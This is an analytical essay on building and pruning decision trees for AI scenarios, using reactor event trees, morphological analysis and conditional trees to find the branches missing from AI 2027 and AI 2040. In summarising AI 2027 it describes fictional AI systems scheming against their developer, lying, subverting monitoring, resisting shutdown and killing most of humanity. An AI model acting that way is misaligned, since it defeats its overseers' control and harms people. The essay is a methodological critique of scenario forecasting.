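# Decision-tree design in long-range AI scenarios: included and omitted branches

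## What is a decision tree in scenario forecasting?

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the US nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, an American president chooses among five policies on advanced AI. A reader commented below the announcement that the options left out a government takeover of the AI companies.

A decision tree is a diagram that sets out choices and uncertain events in the order they occur and branches at each one into the ways it could go. Petroleum engineers and health researchers use such trees. By the convention in PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the tree grows from left to right, with a square for each choice, a circle for each uncertain outcome and a triangle for each end point. A scenario tree applies the same structure to a story about the future, and its author may draw it or leave it implied.

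### The parts of a tree

In a small invented example, a company trains an AI system in 2028 that breaks into computer networks better than any human expert, and the news gets out. Every version of the story begins this way, so this part is the trunk. Over the next year, an AI system either causes a serious accident or does not. This is a chance node because no single actor picks the outcome. Next comes a decision node, where the president chooses a policy for the AI companies, such as requiring licences, pausing the training of larger systems, or leaving the companies alone.

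A branch is one way out of a node, together with everything that follows from it. A path is one route from the start to an ending, such as "accident, then licences". "Something else" is a residual branch, which holds the total probability of all unlisted policies. An axis is a variable that may differ between versions of the story. The two axes here are whether an accident happens and which policy the president adopts.

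The textbook definitions assume one decision maker. The Center for Health Decision Science's *Glossary of Terms* (2017) defines a chance node as a point where one of several events "beyond the control of the decision maker" may take place. By that definition, China's reply to an American offer is a chance event for someone advising the president. The textbook chapter *Decision Trees* calls a chance node a "state-of-nature node", a term that fits accidents better than a government's choices. In AI scenarios, several governments and companies make choices, so it is clearer to use "decision node" for any point where an actor chooses. Whether such a node carries probabilities depends on who is using the tree. A forecaster gives odds for each policy the president might choose, but an adviser helping the president choose has no use for those odds.

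### Multiplying along a path

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 0.5, and the chance of licences after an accident at 0.4. The probability of the whole path is the product:

P(accident and licences) = P(accident) × P(licences | accident) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The vertical bar means "given", so the 0.4 is a conditional probability that applies only if the accident has happened. The full tree looks like this, with invented numbers for the other branches.

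| President's policy | Chance after an accident | Path probability | Chance after no accident | Path probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Pause | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Leave alone | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

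The overall chance of licences is 0.25, the sum of the probabilities of two paths. Multiplying the 0.5 chance of an accident by 0.25 gives 0.125 for "accident, then licences", which is too low because an accident makes licences more likely in this tree.

All of these numbers are also conditional on the trunk. If the chance that a company trains the 2028 system is 0.6, the probability of the path through accident and licences falls from 0.2 to 0.12. Much of the disagreement about AI scenarios is about trunks. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds AI 2040 so implausible that he does not know where to start. Changing the branches would not address his objection, because he rejects the idea that superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task) implies near-omnipotence.

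Ten steps that each have a probability of 0.8, given the steps before them, make a path with a probability of about 0.11, so a story can be believable at every step and still be unlikely overall. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the people whom thezvi quotes, first reacted to AI 2040 by thinking that too many improbable things had to go right. thezvi replies that every scenario contains unlikely events, including the one that actually happens. He is right that a low probability for one detailed path does not by itself discredit a scenario. The relevant probability is the sum over all the paths that lead to the same kind of ending, as with the two paths to licences. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's writers, makes a claim about that sum when he argues that the plan still helps if governments carry it out only partly or badly. A defender of the plan needs that claim to be true, because it is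 not enough to reply that unlikely events happen all the time.

The arithmetic works only if the branches at each node exclude one another, so that if one happens the others do not. If the author added "a new law from Congress" to the president's four policies, a licensing law would belong to two branches and the tree would count its probability twice. The author would have to divide the list differently, for example into licences by law, licences by presidential order, and other laws.

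The branches must also cover every possibility. Without "something else", the probabilities in the table's "after an accident" column add up to only 0.9. A forecaster who scales up the remaining three to reach 1 assigns the missing 0.1 to those policies without any reason to think them more likely. A residual branch easily prevents this, but nobody can write a story about "something else" or prepare for it in any detail, and it can hide outcomes that readers care about. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports the scenario authors' odds for their own plans. An indefinite halt to frontier AI, one of the president's five choices, has no figure of its own there and falls under "Other".

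### Forecast, exploratory scenario, recommendation

Three different products come in the form of a story about the future, and a missing branch is a different fault in each.

If a forecaster gives every branch a probability and the probabilities add up to 1, any omitted outcome has an implied probability of zero, and events can show that to be wrong. A forecast written as a story gives an omitted outcome no probability, so the reader cannot tell whether the author ruled it out or lacked the space to include it. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows one storyline that splits into two endings. According to Hamamoto, when the writing began, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the group, gave roughly even odds that events would move at least as fast as the 2027 date implied. So by his own estimate, about half of the probability lay with slower outcomes that the story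 leaves out.

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five of them for advanced AI and offered them as a map of plausible futures instead of a prediction. It considered attaching likelihoods and decided against it. It also dropped a combination in which powerful open-weight models (AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download) spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. A future's absence from such a set is therefore little evidence that it is improbable. The fair criticism of such a set is that it leaves out a future that would have changed policymakers' decisions if they had had the chance to think it through.

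A recommendation is about what should happen. The AI Futures Project calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' news report *First look* (2026) also treats it as a prescription, in contrast to the predictions of AI 2027. One can consistently recommend a plan without expecting it to happen. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of its preferred plan at 3 to 15 percent.

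The Center for Health Decision Science describes the standard procedure for analysing a decision tree as "averaging and folding back". The analyst gives every ending a value, averages those values at each chance node using the probabilities, and works back to the decision node to choose the branch with the highest average. If licences lead to a good ending with a probability of 0.7 and a pause does so with a probability of 0.6, and a good ending is worth the same on both branches, the analyst chooses licences. An option left out of the tree has no average, so the analyst cannot choose it, however good it is. The AI Futures Project's scenario is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", a claim that covers only the plans the project compared.

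Recommending an option is meant to make it more likely, so low probability is a weak reason for leaving it out of a recommendation. An omission can be justified if the option is impossible or worse than the others, but the author has to state the reason, because readers cannot infer it from the omission.

AI 2040 mixes recommendations and forecasts within a single path. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes good choices by stipulation, while its rivals have to behave believably. The president's decision nodes are therefore recommendations, and China's are forecasts. Overlooking a plausible Chinese reply would be a forecasting error, whereas overlooking a policy open to the president would leave a comparison undone. thezvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, complained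 that one cannot tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism, and adds that many others struggled with the same thing. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, has answered by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The confusion is worst for a takeover of the companies. Because this would be an American act, the authors might have left it out as unwise or as improbable, and each reason calls for a different reply.

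### The tree behind a story

Decision trees grow quickly with each added stage. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare works through a case with two choices and two outcomes at each stage, which has 16 end points after two stages. By the same rule, there are 64 after three and 1,024 after five. That is too many to write out in detail, so anyone writing a story has to "choose one path out of many", as thezvi puts it.

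Some authors draw no forks. The Centre for Future Generations describes Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021, as a single detailed timeline, unlike the sets of several scenarios that the centre's team also studied. It still has a tree, because each event an author asserts excludes others that could have happened instead. In AI 2040, the United States proposes international cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. The story states China's acceptance in one sentence, which excludes the branches where China refuses, stalls until after another American election, or demands terms that no president would sign.

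A reader can recover much of the tree by going through the text event by event, asking who, if anyone, chose each event and what else could have happened. This is hardest in the trunk, where the text doesn't mark any forks. The reader who noticed that the scenario had no takeover branch found a place for one in a line about the 2028 election campaign, a year before the president chooses among five options.

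Writing a plan out as a story is a useful way to test it. According to Hamamoto, AI 2040 calls this "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most policy proposals fall apart once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. This method is good for finding weak steps in a path but much less good for finding missing branches, since an author can make every step plausible without noticing an alternative.

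### A missing option and a missing axis

"Takeover is missing" can mean that the president's list leaves out that one option, or that no part of the tree covers who controls the companies.

In the small tree above, a tax on computing power would be a missing option. Listing it gives the president a fifth policy, whose probability is taken from "something else". Ownership of the companies is a separate axis, because a government can license or pause both private companies and ones it owns. Adding this axis, with two values, turns the four policies into eight combinations, a few of which make little sense because it is hard for a state to leave alone a company that it runs.

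A missing branch is a missing axis if it could be true together with most of the branches already listed, and a missing option if it would replace them. The comment on AI 2040 reads at first like a request for a sixth policy, but its writer also imagines the government taking over "with or without a shutdown". Because a takeover could happen in either case, it belongs on a separate axis.

If the forecaster is honest about what the listed branches add up to, a total below 1 can reveal a missing option. It can't reveal a missing axis, such as whether companies are private or state-owned. The 0.4 probability of licences after an accident already covers both kinds of company, so two quite different futures sit in the same row even though the branches exclude one another and the columns sum to 1. Adding a residual branch wouldn't separate them.

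A decision tree can include an axis but define it too coarsely. One of the nine yes-or-no variables that the Centre for Future Generations used is an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. It is true when both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other. Investments above 10 billion dollars, nationalisation of domestic companies and far-reaching public-private partnerships all count equally as evidence. A search of the document for "nationalisation" would find the word, but the variable has the same value whether a state owns its AI companies or only funds them. Merging the two cases is harmless if the same events follow from both, but it does a lot of harm if ownership determines who can order a training run to stop.

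## How is a scenario tree built?

An author who builds the tree before writing the story sets the question and the end date, lists the actors and uncertainties, chooses the axes and their values, orders the nodes, estimates the probabilities, prunes the tree, and chooses which paths to write up.

Four existing methods each cover part of this work. Engineers who study reactor accidents draw event trees, which follow an accident through the success or failure of each safety system. Corporate planners use a two-axis grid to produce four contrasting stories quickly. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology from the late 1940s, lists every combination of values and removes the contradictory ones. The newest method, the conditional tree, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It selects questions for the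 tree by how much their answers would change a final forecast.

### The question and the end date

The final question determines which branches are relevant. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests its method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. For that question, state ownership of AI companies matters only as far as it changes the probability of extinction. If the question were who controls the most capable AI systems in 2040, ownership would be part of the answer, so the tree would have to include it.

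A scenario tree also needs a defined starting point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* defines an event tree as starting with an event that challenges a plant's operation and ending in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. In a scenario tree, the trunk serves as the initiating event.

Intermediate dates are easy to get wrong. McCaslin and colleagues began by asking everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070. These years didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers let participants propose their own. If an author expects superintelligence in 2029 but places the first node in 2030, every decision that could have prevented it falls in the trunk, before the tree branches.

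### Actors and uncertainties

Reactor engineers can take their list of branch points from the design of the plant, which has a known set of safety systems. AI scenario writers have no such design for the next fifteen years, so they have to get the list from people. One way is to interview them, and another is to have them play the actors in the scenario, as the AI Futures Project did in tabletop exercises before it wrote AI 2027.

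McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that would substantially change that person's estimate of extinction risk and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree. The team then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

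A list made this way reflects the interests of the people interviewed. About 20 percent of the interview questions concerned alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), compared with 12 percent of the AI questions on popular forecasting sites. Social, political and economic questions made up 24 percent of the interview questions and 33 percent of those on the forecasting sites. These differences are not surprising, since the experts had been asked about extinction, but an author who interviews only AI safety researchers should expect few suggestions about who might own AI companies.

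The UK government's *Futures Toolkit* warns that planners who vary a numerical model's assumptions to get high, medium and low results still rely on a fixed view of how the system works, which becomes less reliable as the world changes. A scenario tree with fast, medium and slow AI progress has this weakness if private companies run the labs in every branch.

It is better to list too much at this stage. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, recommends including even values that look dubious. In his example, from workshops for an education ministry, "moral values" appeared among the things a school might assess in its students. Some people would object to assessing them, but Ritchey argues that leaving the item out hides a result the model ought to show. By the same reasoning, an author who thinks a government takeover would be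 a disaster should still list it.

### Which uncertainties get a node

To build a two-axis grid, planners rank the drivers of change by importance and uncertainty. According to *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide from FoAM, a network of arts and research studios, they usually take the top two or three as axes. With two axes, the extremes make four corners, each of which becomes a story. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* traces the procedure to Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*. A UK government workshop plan, *Scenarios*, allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes, after an earlier workshop on the drivers.

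Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the grid for testing whether a policy holds up in a range of environments. That range is limited, because the four environments differ only on the grid's two axes. If the axes are US–China relations and the pace of AI progress, a policy can succeed in all four environments but would fail in a world with no private companies to regulate. FoAM finds that the method produces useful caricatures of the present more than radically imaginative futures. This is probably because planners tend to leave everything that isn't on the axes as it is today.

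Conditional trees put numbers on the same idea of ranking by importance and uncertainty. The measure is the value of information (VOI): how far the answer to a question would move a forecaster's estimate of the final outcome, averaged over the possible answers. McCaslin and colleagues use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With c for the event in question and U for the final outcome, its usual form is:

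VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero when the new probability q equals the old probability p, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2040 a probability of 10 percent. One event has a 30 percent chance of happening and would double that estimate to 20 percent. If it doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to about 5.7 percent, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10 percent. A second event would raise the estimate to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening. The formula gives about 0.031 for the first event and 0.011 for the second, which are 6.7 and 2.4 percent of the maximum of 0.469, the score for a question whose answer would settle the matter completely. The first event scores nearly three times as high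 because it is much more likely, although the second would be far more alarming if it happened.

In the AI study, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. The team compared thirteen of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and nine of the thirteen scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best question from the sites.

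This is modest evidence. The site questions were a weak comparison because their writers had not been trying to predict extinction. All eight raters belonged to a group sceptical of the risk, with an average estimate of 0.25 percent. The scores measure how much the raters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. The raters also disagreed a great deal, and for every question at least one rater expected to learn little or nothing from it.

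The method's clearest later use is Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series where anyone can forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and the extinction question conditional on each indicator. The series opened on the day the institute released its study, so it extends the original case without testing the method on a new subject. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's tree. That would help two people see where they disagree, but both would overlook whatever the tree's creator left out.

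### Axes, values and combinations

After choosing the axes, the author gives each one a set of values. The number of combinations is the number of values on each axis multiplied together. Six axes with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a seventh raises this to 2,187. At 2,000 words per story, writing all 729 would take almost 1.5 million words.

The temptation is to drop an axis. A small grid with two values on each of three axes shows what happens. The axes are control of the labs (private or state), US–China relations (deal or rivalry) and the pace of AI progress (fast or slow), which give eight combinations:

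| Relations | Pace | Private labs | State-controlled labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Fast | Companies compete within limits that inspectors enforce | Two governments run their own projects under agreed limits |
| Deal | Slow | Companies wait for permission to train larger systems | The government halts its own training runs |
| Rivalry | Fast | Companies race one another as well as China | A single national project races China's |
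| Rivalry | Slow | Companies run short of money or ideas while the governments trade sanctions | A national project stalls, and no independent lab is left to try something else |

Without the control axis, the last two columns merge and four combinations remain: deal and fast, deal and slow, rivalry and fast, rivalry and slow. These cover every pairing of relations and pace, so the grid looks complete. But the author still has to put someone in charge of the labs in each story, and the easiest choice is whoever runs them now, so all four stories end up being about private companies.

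Dropping the value "slow" would also leave four combinations, but a reader would soon notice that each one had "fast" in its name.

Morphological analysis lets an author keep more axes by making the combinations quicker to check. Zwicky meant it for problems with many dimensions that are hard to measure, as Ritchey (2002) explains in *General Morphological Analysis*. The analyst checks pairs of values instead of reading all 729 combinations. Six axes form 15 pairs, and each pair of axes has nine pairs of values, so there are 135 checks. Each impossible pair rules out the 81 combinations that contain it. The method saves more work on larger problems. Ritchey says that a few hundred checks are enough for 100,000 combinations.

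Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for calling a pair incompatible. A plan for Swedish bomb shelters could not put them only in the largest cities and also give everyone the same quality of shelter, because that is a logical contradiction. Empirical incompatibility depends on what people know about the world. A strategy of preventing the hazard doesn't fit earthquakes, for example, because nobody can yet prevent one. On normative grounds, Swedish fire chiefs rejected giving a rescue service specialised equipment without the training to use it. They agreed it was possible but considered it bad policy. Ritchey wants analysts to label normative judgements so that nobody presents an undesirable combination as an impossible one.

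If a value fits nothing on another axis, his software requires the analyst to add an entry such as "None of the above" to that axis. This keeps the misfit from blocking combinations that are otherwise possible. The added entry resembles a residual branch but covers only one axis.

Checking values in pairs can miss conflicts that appear only when three are combined. For example, if three national projects each need 40 percent of the world's AI chips, any two can go ahead together, but there aren't enough chips for all three.

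According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), removing contradictory combinations usually eliminates 90 or even 99 percent of the total. For 729 combinations, that would leave between about 7 and 73. However, he noted in an earlier article that models of the long-term future often keep far more, because it is hard to rule out many developments with confidence. If a set of long-range AI scenarios contains only a handful of stories, some combinations were probably removed for other reasons. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, also selected for relevance when it reduced the 512 combinations of its nine variables to about ten scenarios.

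### Putting the nodes in order

A scenario tree shows the order of events, which a grid or table of combinations does not. The combination "state control and rivalry" could come about because rivalry drove Washington to take over the labs, or because the takeover alarmed Beijing and led to rivalry. A tree has to separate these two paths, since a president who wants to avoid the combination would have to act at a different point in each.

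Event trees offer the most careful treatment of order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) describes them as modified decision trees, renamed because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and leave few decisions to make. It is an appendix to a large study of reactor risk, which a later commission guide calls the first major application of probabilistic risk assessment.

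Its teaching example starts with a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape from a reactor. Five safety functions follow: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat, and keeping the building intact. Each can succeed or fail, so the first drawing of the tree has 2⁵ = 32 sequences. The engineers put a function early if its failure affects the others. Stopping the chain reaction comes first because without it the core could overheat even if the cooling water arrived.

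A simplified tree leaves out the shutdown and splits core cooling into an injection of water in the first minutes and a longer period of recirculation. This again makes 32 sequences, but many are meaningless. If the injection fails, the core melts whether or not recirculation works, and the building will eventually fail in any case. Removing choices that make no difference leaves 12 sequences.

Cooling, heat removal and the removal of radioactivity all depend on electric power, so one power failure can disable them together. If a tree left out power, anyone who treated the systems' failures as independent would badly underestimate the chance that they happen together. The tree would still look finished, because it would show a success and a failure for every safety system.

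In an AI scenario tree, a change in who controls the labs belongs before decisions such as whether to release a system or stop training one, because it changes who makes them. But a takeover of the labs could come either before or after an agreement with China. An author who is unsure of the order can put the takeover node in both places, though this makes the tree larger.

### Estimating the probabilities

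The grid and morphological analysis require no probabilities. An event tree needs one at every branch, and the engineers got these probabilities from fault trees. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a cooling system that doesn't run, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Data on the parts then give a probability of failure for the whole system, even if it has never failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used this approach to estimate one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

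There are no failure records for presidents or treaties, so forecasters have to judge these probabilities, and they can easily contradict themselves. In their main survey, McCaslin and colleagues therefore checked that each person's overall probability for the outcome was at least as large as the probability of it happening through the event in question. For example, someone who gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance cannot consistently believe that an event has a 10 percent chance of happening and that the catastrophe would then be 20 percent likely, because that path alone contributes 2 percent.

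The number of judgements grows as fast as the tree. The small grid needs seven: one for control of the labs, two for relations (given each kind of control) and four for pace. The tree with 729 combinations needs 728. An author who treats the six axes as independent needs only twelve, but must then assume that rivalry with China has no bearing on whether the government takes over the labs. According to the engineers' appendix, the form of a tree does not imply independence. A full set of conditional forecasts for just four yes-or-no questions covers sixteen combinations, and McCaslin and colleagues considered this so laborious that they asked only the superforecasters to do it.

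### Pruning

Authors usually cut a branch because it is improbable, has little effect, resembles another branch, or contradicts itself. Cutting a branch for any of these reasons can leave out something that matters.

Low probability is the most common reason and depends heavily on how finely the author has divided the tree. The average probability of 729 combinations is about 0.14 percent, so a rule that removed everything below 1 percent could remove nearly all of them. The small grid has the same problem. Suppose state control has a probability of 0.2, and rivalry follows it with a probability of 0.8. Let fast progress have a probability of 0.7 under state control with rivalry and 0.3 under state control with a deal. The four state-control combinations then have these probabilities:

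| Combination under state control | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rivalry, fast | 0.112 |
| Rivalry, slow | 0.048 |
| Deal, fast | 0.012 |
| Deal, slow | 0.028 |

A cut-off at 5 percent removes three of the four state-control stories, which have a total probability of 0.088. The only one left is a race with China. Readers would conclude that a takeover leads to an arms race, although the author's estimates give other results almost half the probability. Adding up related branches before applying the cut-off avoids this.

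Consequences matter as well as probability. The reactor engineers had to narrow down hundreds or thousands of combinations of pipe size, break location and working equipment. In an appendix, they warn against eliminating possibilities with relatively high probabilities or large consequences, since this would understate the risk. The study as a whole ranks accidents by how much they contribute to that risk, so an unlikely accident stays in if its consequences would be bad enough.

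Cutting a question because it has little effect is safe only if its effect doesn't depend on another question. Suppose a deal with China and rivalry with China are equally likely, and the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent in either case if the labs are private. If the state controls the labs, the risk is 5 percent under a deal and 15 percent under rivalry. Learning only that the state has taken control leaves the estimate at 10 percent, so the question of who controls the labs has a VOI of zero. But once relations with China are known, the answer changes the risk by half. The superforecasters' sixteen combinations could have revealed this kind of effect, but only among four questions that had already scored well on their own.

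Quick screening adds its own errors. To check the screening, McCaslin and colleagues kept two random questions from those that both groups of screeners had put in the bottom half. One of them, about AI systems making purchases on their own, later ranked second among the questions for 2030, based on the experts' answers. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the ranking is uncertain, but the team concluded that the screening had predicted the later results poorly.

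Branches that look similar can still differ in their consequences. The reactor engineers considered merging sequences in which the containment building fails whether or not heat removal works. They kept them separate because heat removal affects how and when the building fails, and therefore the release of radioactivity. According to Ritchey, an analyst can merge two neighbouring values if they have been judged identically against every other axis. An analyst might judge "strictly licensed companies" and "state-run labs" identically against the pace of progress, but would probably judge them differently against an axis for who can dismiss a lab's chief executive, so the two would not meet Ritchey's condition.

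Self-contradiction is the most defensible reason for cutting a branch, which makes a mistaken cut on those grounds hard to challenge. Ritchey warns in particular against ruling out a pair of values because of an indirect link between them. For example, an author might reason that governments take over labs in order to race, and so rule out "state control" with "slow" progress. But that argument depends on rivalry, which already has its own axis. Ruling out the pair also removes the scenario in which a government takes over the labs under a deal to stop them, and progress is slow. Some apparent contradictions are really forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations discarded as unrealistic any US–China arms race without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because it assumed that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority.

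The probability of any omitted branch belongs in the residual branch. Ritchey also insists that analysts write down the reason for each judgement as they make it, because they will forget it and be asked for it later.

Careful pruning cannot show that the original list was complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded this about its own study, which had screened thousands of accident paths, but thought it unlikely that the engineers had missed anything that would change the overall risk much. It had good reason to be confident, because the engineers had identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant and knew that a large release required the fuel to melt. An AI scenario has no comparable event that every serious outcome requires.

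### Choosing the paths to write

Even a well-pruned tree has more paths than anyone will read, so its builders have to choose which ones to write up. The most probable path is a sensible choice for a forecast, but the useful paths for testing a plan are those on which the plan works differently, and several of these may be unlikely. With a two-axis grid, builders write up the four corners, which makes the stories easy to tell apart but leaves out mixed cases such as a partial deal.

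Authors can keep a branch they don't write up by turning it into a set of forecasting questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to attach clusters of questions to each imagined future, so that the answers give early signs of which one is emerging. For a takeover of the labs, a question might be whether a US official will have a veto over a company's model releases by the end of 2028. Such a question takes a few lines, so an author with room for only two endings can still include it.

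## Which branches do AI 2027 and AI 2040 contain?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, has one fork and two endings. *AI 2040*, from July 2026, has five branches and follows one in detail. Neither has a branch that begins with a government takeover of the AI companies, although the president in *AI 2027* comes close to a takeover more than once.

### The trunk of AI 2027

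The trunk runs from mid-2025 to October 2027. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, so each system helps build the next. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-2, and passes it to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. The safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

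AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also explored many other branches, which the main text doesn't list. Each exercise produces a single path, so 25 exercises are a small sample of a large tree. If players would nationalise OpenBrain in 5 percent of exercises, the chance that it never happens in 25 independent exercises is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent.

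At several points in the trunk, officials make a choice about who controls AI development:

| Date in the story | Who chooses | What they do | What they reject or keep in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China's leader | Starts to nationalise Chinese AI research | Leaving it to separate companies |
| February 2027 | US president | Adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract | Nationalising OpenBrain |
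| August 2027 | White House | Tightens chip export limits and wiretaps OpenBrain employees | Seizing other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, attacking Chinese data centres, a treaty |
| October 2027 | White House | Sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders | Replacing OpenBrain's chief executive |

The story follows only one side of each choice. Of the options not taken, nationalisation gets the fullest treatment. In February 2027 a staffer drafts a memo for the president with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the tech industry argue that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off. Readers therefore learn who could take the option and why he doesn't. His reason is rather weak, since the advisers have an obvious interest in the answer. A president with other advisers might have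 nationalised the company that month, and the theft of Agent-2 soon afterwards would give even this president a reason to reconsider.

AI 2027 describes more forks in its footnotes and side boxes. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. There would then be no memo to leak and probably no vote on Agent-4, so this unmarked chance node may matter more than the fork that AI 2027 draws. In the trunk, AI systems start to reason in a form that people can't read, but according to a side box, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if they went on thinking in English.

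One footnote gives the reasons for omitting a branch in which Congress or the courts stop OpenBrain: they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Because the footnote gives these reasons, readers who think Congress could act in time know which claims to dispute.

### The vote and the two endings

The marked fork in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027, when the Oversight Committee decides whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes. The authors give no odds for the vote, but they wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same starting point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control, which took several attempts because the starting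 point was already so bad.

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The president never uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), the US law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. The government keeps its seats on the committee, but they give it little control once Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring and the members accept almost everything it recommends.

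In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, finds that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. The replacement is less capable but reasons in English that people can follow. Because of the delay, OpenBrain loses its lead over China. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

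AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization". The term usually means growing government control of companies through many separate policies, without ownership, so it is a mild term for closing five companies' main projects. A government takeover goes further and gives the government the final say over what a lab develops and releases, through ownership or compulsion. The five rivals lose that say completely, though their leaders consent. OpenBrain's position is less clear. An enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve any change to the rules its AI systems follow. The government can probably block a decision there but cannot make one alone.

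All this depends on the companies' cooperation. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the rivals' leaders accept nominal payments for their computing power, get places in the merged company, and don't sue. In another footnote, they write that resistance from the chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", but the scenario has no branch where this happens.

In AI 2027, the government uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to merge the labs only after the vote to slow down. The same merger could make sense in a race, because the White House drew up the plan in August in case China threatened America's lead. At the end of 2027, the companies are separate in the race ending and merged in the slowdown ending. Merged companies don't race until February 2028, when the president in the slowdown ending rejects a deal with China and decides to win outright. AI 2027 has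 no slowdown that leaves the companies separate.

Readers asked for a third ending to AI 2027, which had already invited people to write their own branches, with prizes planned for the best. AI 2027 also said that it did not recommend its slowdown ending, and promised recommendations in later work, which became AI 2040.

### A variant with closer rivals

Before that, the AI Futures Project published another version of the first story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This version keeps the race in 2027 but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of that year. It also has Agent-4 fight back when OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

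Keeping the dates the same is sensible because it rules out faster or slower progress as the cause of any difference in outcome. But changing both how close the rivals are and whether Agent-4 complies makes it hard to tell which is responsible. To separate their effects, someone would have to write the two missing versions, one with close rivals and a compliant Agent-4, and the other with distant rivals and an Agent-4 that resists.

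Close rivals would also make a takeover harder to carry out. The president could fairly easily justify taking computers from companies that have fallen behind and selling them to a clear leader. If three companies were a month apart, the president would have to choose one, and the other two would have much more reason to sue.

### The five plans of AI 2040

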